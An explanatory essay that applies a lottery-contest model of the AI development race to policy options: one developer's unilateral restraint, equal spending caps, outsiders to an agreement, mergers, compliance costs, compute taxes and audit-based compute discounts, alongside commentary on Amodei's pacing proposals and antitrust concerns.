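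Amodei's evidence for this influence is his own account of his company's recruiting. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that the best practices are still far from good enough. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can have this influence without leading.

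The entrant could also pay for safety research that everyone can use. In the earlier example of shared research, three developers with budgets of 40 each contributed 10. If a fourth joins with the same budget, all four contribute 8, and total research rises only from 30 to 32. Three quarters of the entrant's contribution replaces what the others would have paid. The benefit is larger if the entrant does work that the others couldn't or wouldn't do. A model of this needs separate totals for race spending and research spending.

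Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that entry by a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments, although in their model dividing the same resources among more firms makes the race riskier.

### One developer holds back

Suppose one of three developers cuts its spending from 22.2 to 10 and keeps it there. Each of the others now faces 10 plus the remaining rival's spending. If both spend x, the best-reply formula gives

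10 + 2x = √(100 × (10 + x)).

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives x² − 15x − 225 = 0, so x is 24.3 and total spending is 58.5. The first developer spends 12.2 less than before, and its rivals together spend 4.1 more. Its expected payoff falls from 11.1 to 7.1, while each rival's rises to 17.2.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the July letter as a prisoner's dilemma in which no company can step back alone. Critics asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves, and The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists this objection alongside regulatory capture and naivety about China. In the calculation, a single company can hold back, but it bears the loss alone and its rivals undo a third of the effect, which partly answers the objection.

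When one developer cuts its spending, the others may spend more or less. A developer's best reply is highest when its rivals spend 25 in total, a quarter of the prize. In the base case, each developer's rivals spend 44.4 in total, so when one developer cuts back, the others spend more. Once that total is below 25, a further cut leads them to spend less.

With two developers, each faces rival spending of exactly 25. If one cuts to 10, the other's best reply falls to 21.6. The total then falls by 18.4, from 50 to 31.6, although the first developer cut only 15. One-sided restraint therefore works better in a race between two developers than in a race among three. It also works better when a dominant leader's smaller rivals hold back, because the leader then spends less too.

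Gan finds a different turning point in his model of the takeoff period. If one of n developers cuts back slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is more than n(n − 2) times the value each developer gets from surviving, whether or not it wins. That multiple is 0 with two developers, 3 with three and 8 with four, so here too restraint spreads more easily when there are fewer developers.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model, the first large stage of building it, by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If the delay had the same effect as cutting six weeks of spending from Anthropic's year, its two rivals in the base case would each raise their spending from 22.2 to 22.7, and the total would fall by 2.4%. The comparison is loose because a company that postpones training still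 has to pay for the compute it has ordered and can use it for something else.

### A limit for everyone

If all three developers spend 10, for a total of 30, each expects to gain 23.3 instead of 11.1. But a developer that secretly switches to its best reply would spend 24.7 and expect to gain 30.6, leaving the other two with 12.4 each. Each developer therefore wants proof that the others are complying. Lawfare quotes one leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside every company is meant to provide that proof.

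The limit would be profitable for the three companies even if AI posed no danger, because it would save them a combined 36.7. Competition authorities have to ask whether companies want a limit for safety or for profit, and in the model they cannot tell from spending alone. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that authorities could treat a pacing agreement as a pact between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

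Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits. In another Lawfare article, supporters of clearer rules argue that companies need legal protection to cooperate on catastrophic risks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Gan suggests treating safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. The lottery contest can't settle the dispute because it has a fixed prize and no customers who might suffer if better models arrived later.

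The form of the limit also matters. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. The earlier race between unequal developers A, B and C shows when a leader has most to gain:

| Rule | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 21.8 | 11.1 | 4.0 |
| Everyone halves its spending | 34.2 | 22.2 | 12.0 |
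| Everyone spends 13.3, the amount C spends now | 22.7 | 20.0 | 17.3 |

If every developer halves its spending, A keeps its 47% chance of winning and saves half its outlay. Under the equal cap, A gives up its lead and gains almost nothing. A leader therefore shows more concern for safety by supporting an equal cap than by asking everyone to cut spending by the same proportion.

#### A rival outside the agreement

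Some developers may stay outside any agreement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Suppose two developers limit their spending to 10 and the third, in another country, does not agree to a limit. The third raises its spending only from 22.2 to 24.7, so the total still falls to 44.7, but its chance of winning rises from 33% to 55%.

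The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes how Amodei's plan deals with this by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In the model, such controls raise the outsider's unit cost, which has to go from 1 to 2.2 to return its chance of winning to a third. The controls could be weaker if the outsider had started well behind the other two.

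### A merger or an exit

If two of the three developers merge, the total falls from 66.7 to 50, provided the merged company pays the same for compute as either did before. The same happens if one developer leaves. Cheaper compute would offset some of the fall, but the merged company would have to halve its unit cost to bring the total back to 66.7.

The company that stays out of the merger gains most. Its expected payoff rises from 11.1 to 25, while the merging companies' combined payoff rises only from 22.2 to 25. If there were four developers and two merged, their combined payoff would fall from 12.5 to 11.1, so they would need some other reason to merge. A government that wanted fewer developers therefore could not count on companies to merge on their own.

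Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. But each remaining developer spends 25 instead of 22.2, which could increase the danger if the risk depends only on the developer that goes furthest, as in Polborn's model.

#### Rules that keep newcomers out

Safety rules can have a similar effect without a merger. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would create a cartel, because only established companies could afford to comply. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is about 1% of Anthropic's compute spending at its 2026 rate. A newcomer that spent $500 million a year on compute would struggle to pay the same bill, though it would presumably need a smaller evaluation.

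Suppose each developer must pay a fixed sum to follow the rules, however much it spends on the race. The sum doesn't change anyone's best reply, so three developers that stay in the race still spend 66.7 in total. A fourth developer would expect to gain only 6.3 before paying the sum, so it stays out if the sum is higher than that. If the sum is above 11.1, only two developers remain and total spending drops to 50.

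Blocking the fourth developer is worth 4.9 to each incumbent, the difference between 11.1 and 6.3 before rounding. A compliance cost high enough to keep the newcomer out would exceed that gain if the incumbents paid the same amount. They therefore profit from the rules only if compliance costs them less than 4.9 and the newcomer more than 6.3. Companies that already have the required staff and evaluators might meet this condition, so the critics' argument depends on how the cost of compliance varies with a company's size and experience.

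### Dearer compute

Amodei's essays and the Accord rely on evaluators, standards and limits, but a government could also slow the race by taxing compute. If a 10% tax raises the unit cost to 1.1 for all three developers, total effective spending falls by 9%, to 2/0.033 = 60.6. The developers still pay 66.7 in total, of which 6.1 goes to the government.

The developers' payoffs don't change, because they buy less compute but have the same chances of winning the same prize. Compute sellers lose 9% of their sales. This assumes that they don't change their pre-tax prices. If they had a fixed stock of chips, they might absorb the tax by lowering their prices, and the race would use as much compute as before.

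The tax would have to be 12.5% to cancel the effect of a fourth developer. In the race where danger rises with spending and each developer would lose 100 in a disaster, a 10% tax lowers total spending from 48.7 to 45.3 and the chance of disaster from 9.3% to 8.7%. The tax has less effect here than in the plain lottery contest because the developers already hold back in response to the danger.

A price rise for one developer reduces total effective spending about a third as much as a rise for everyone, to 2/0.031 = 64.5. That developer cuts its effective spending to 18.7 and its expected payoff falls to 8.4, while its rivals each spend 22.9 and expect 12.6. Export controls and chip shortages can affect developers unequally in this way.

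*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of a paper written with Emery-Xu and Trager, concludes that changing prices alone isn't an especially promising way to improve safety. It suggests making the price depend on what developers do, for example by giving a discount to those that pass a safety audit.

In the base case, a 10% discount on compute for developers that pass the audit is a strong incentive. If the other two developers have the discount, passing raises the third's payoff from 8.2 to 11.1, so it would pay up to 2.9 to pass. But when all three have it, they buy 74.1 units of compute in total instead of 66.7. A 10% surcharge on developers that fail is almost as strong an incentive, worth 2.7 to a developer whose rivals have both passed, and total compute stays at 66.7 when everyone passes.
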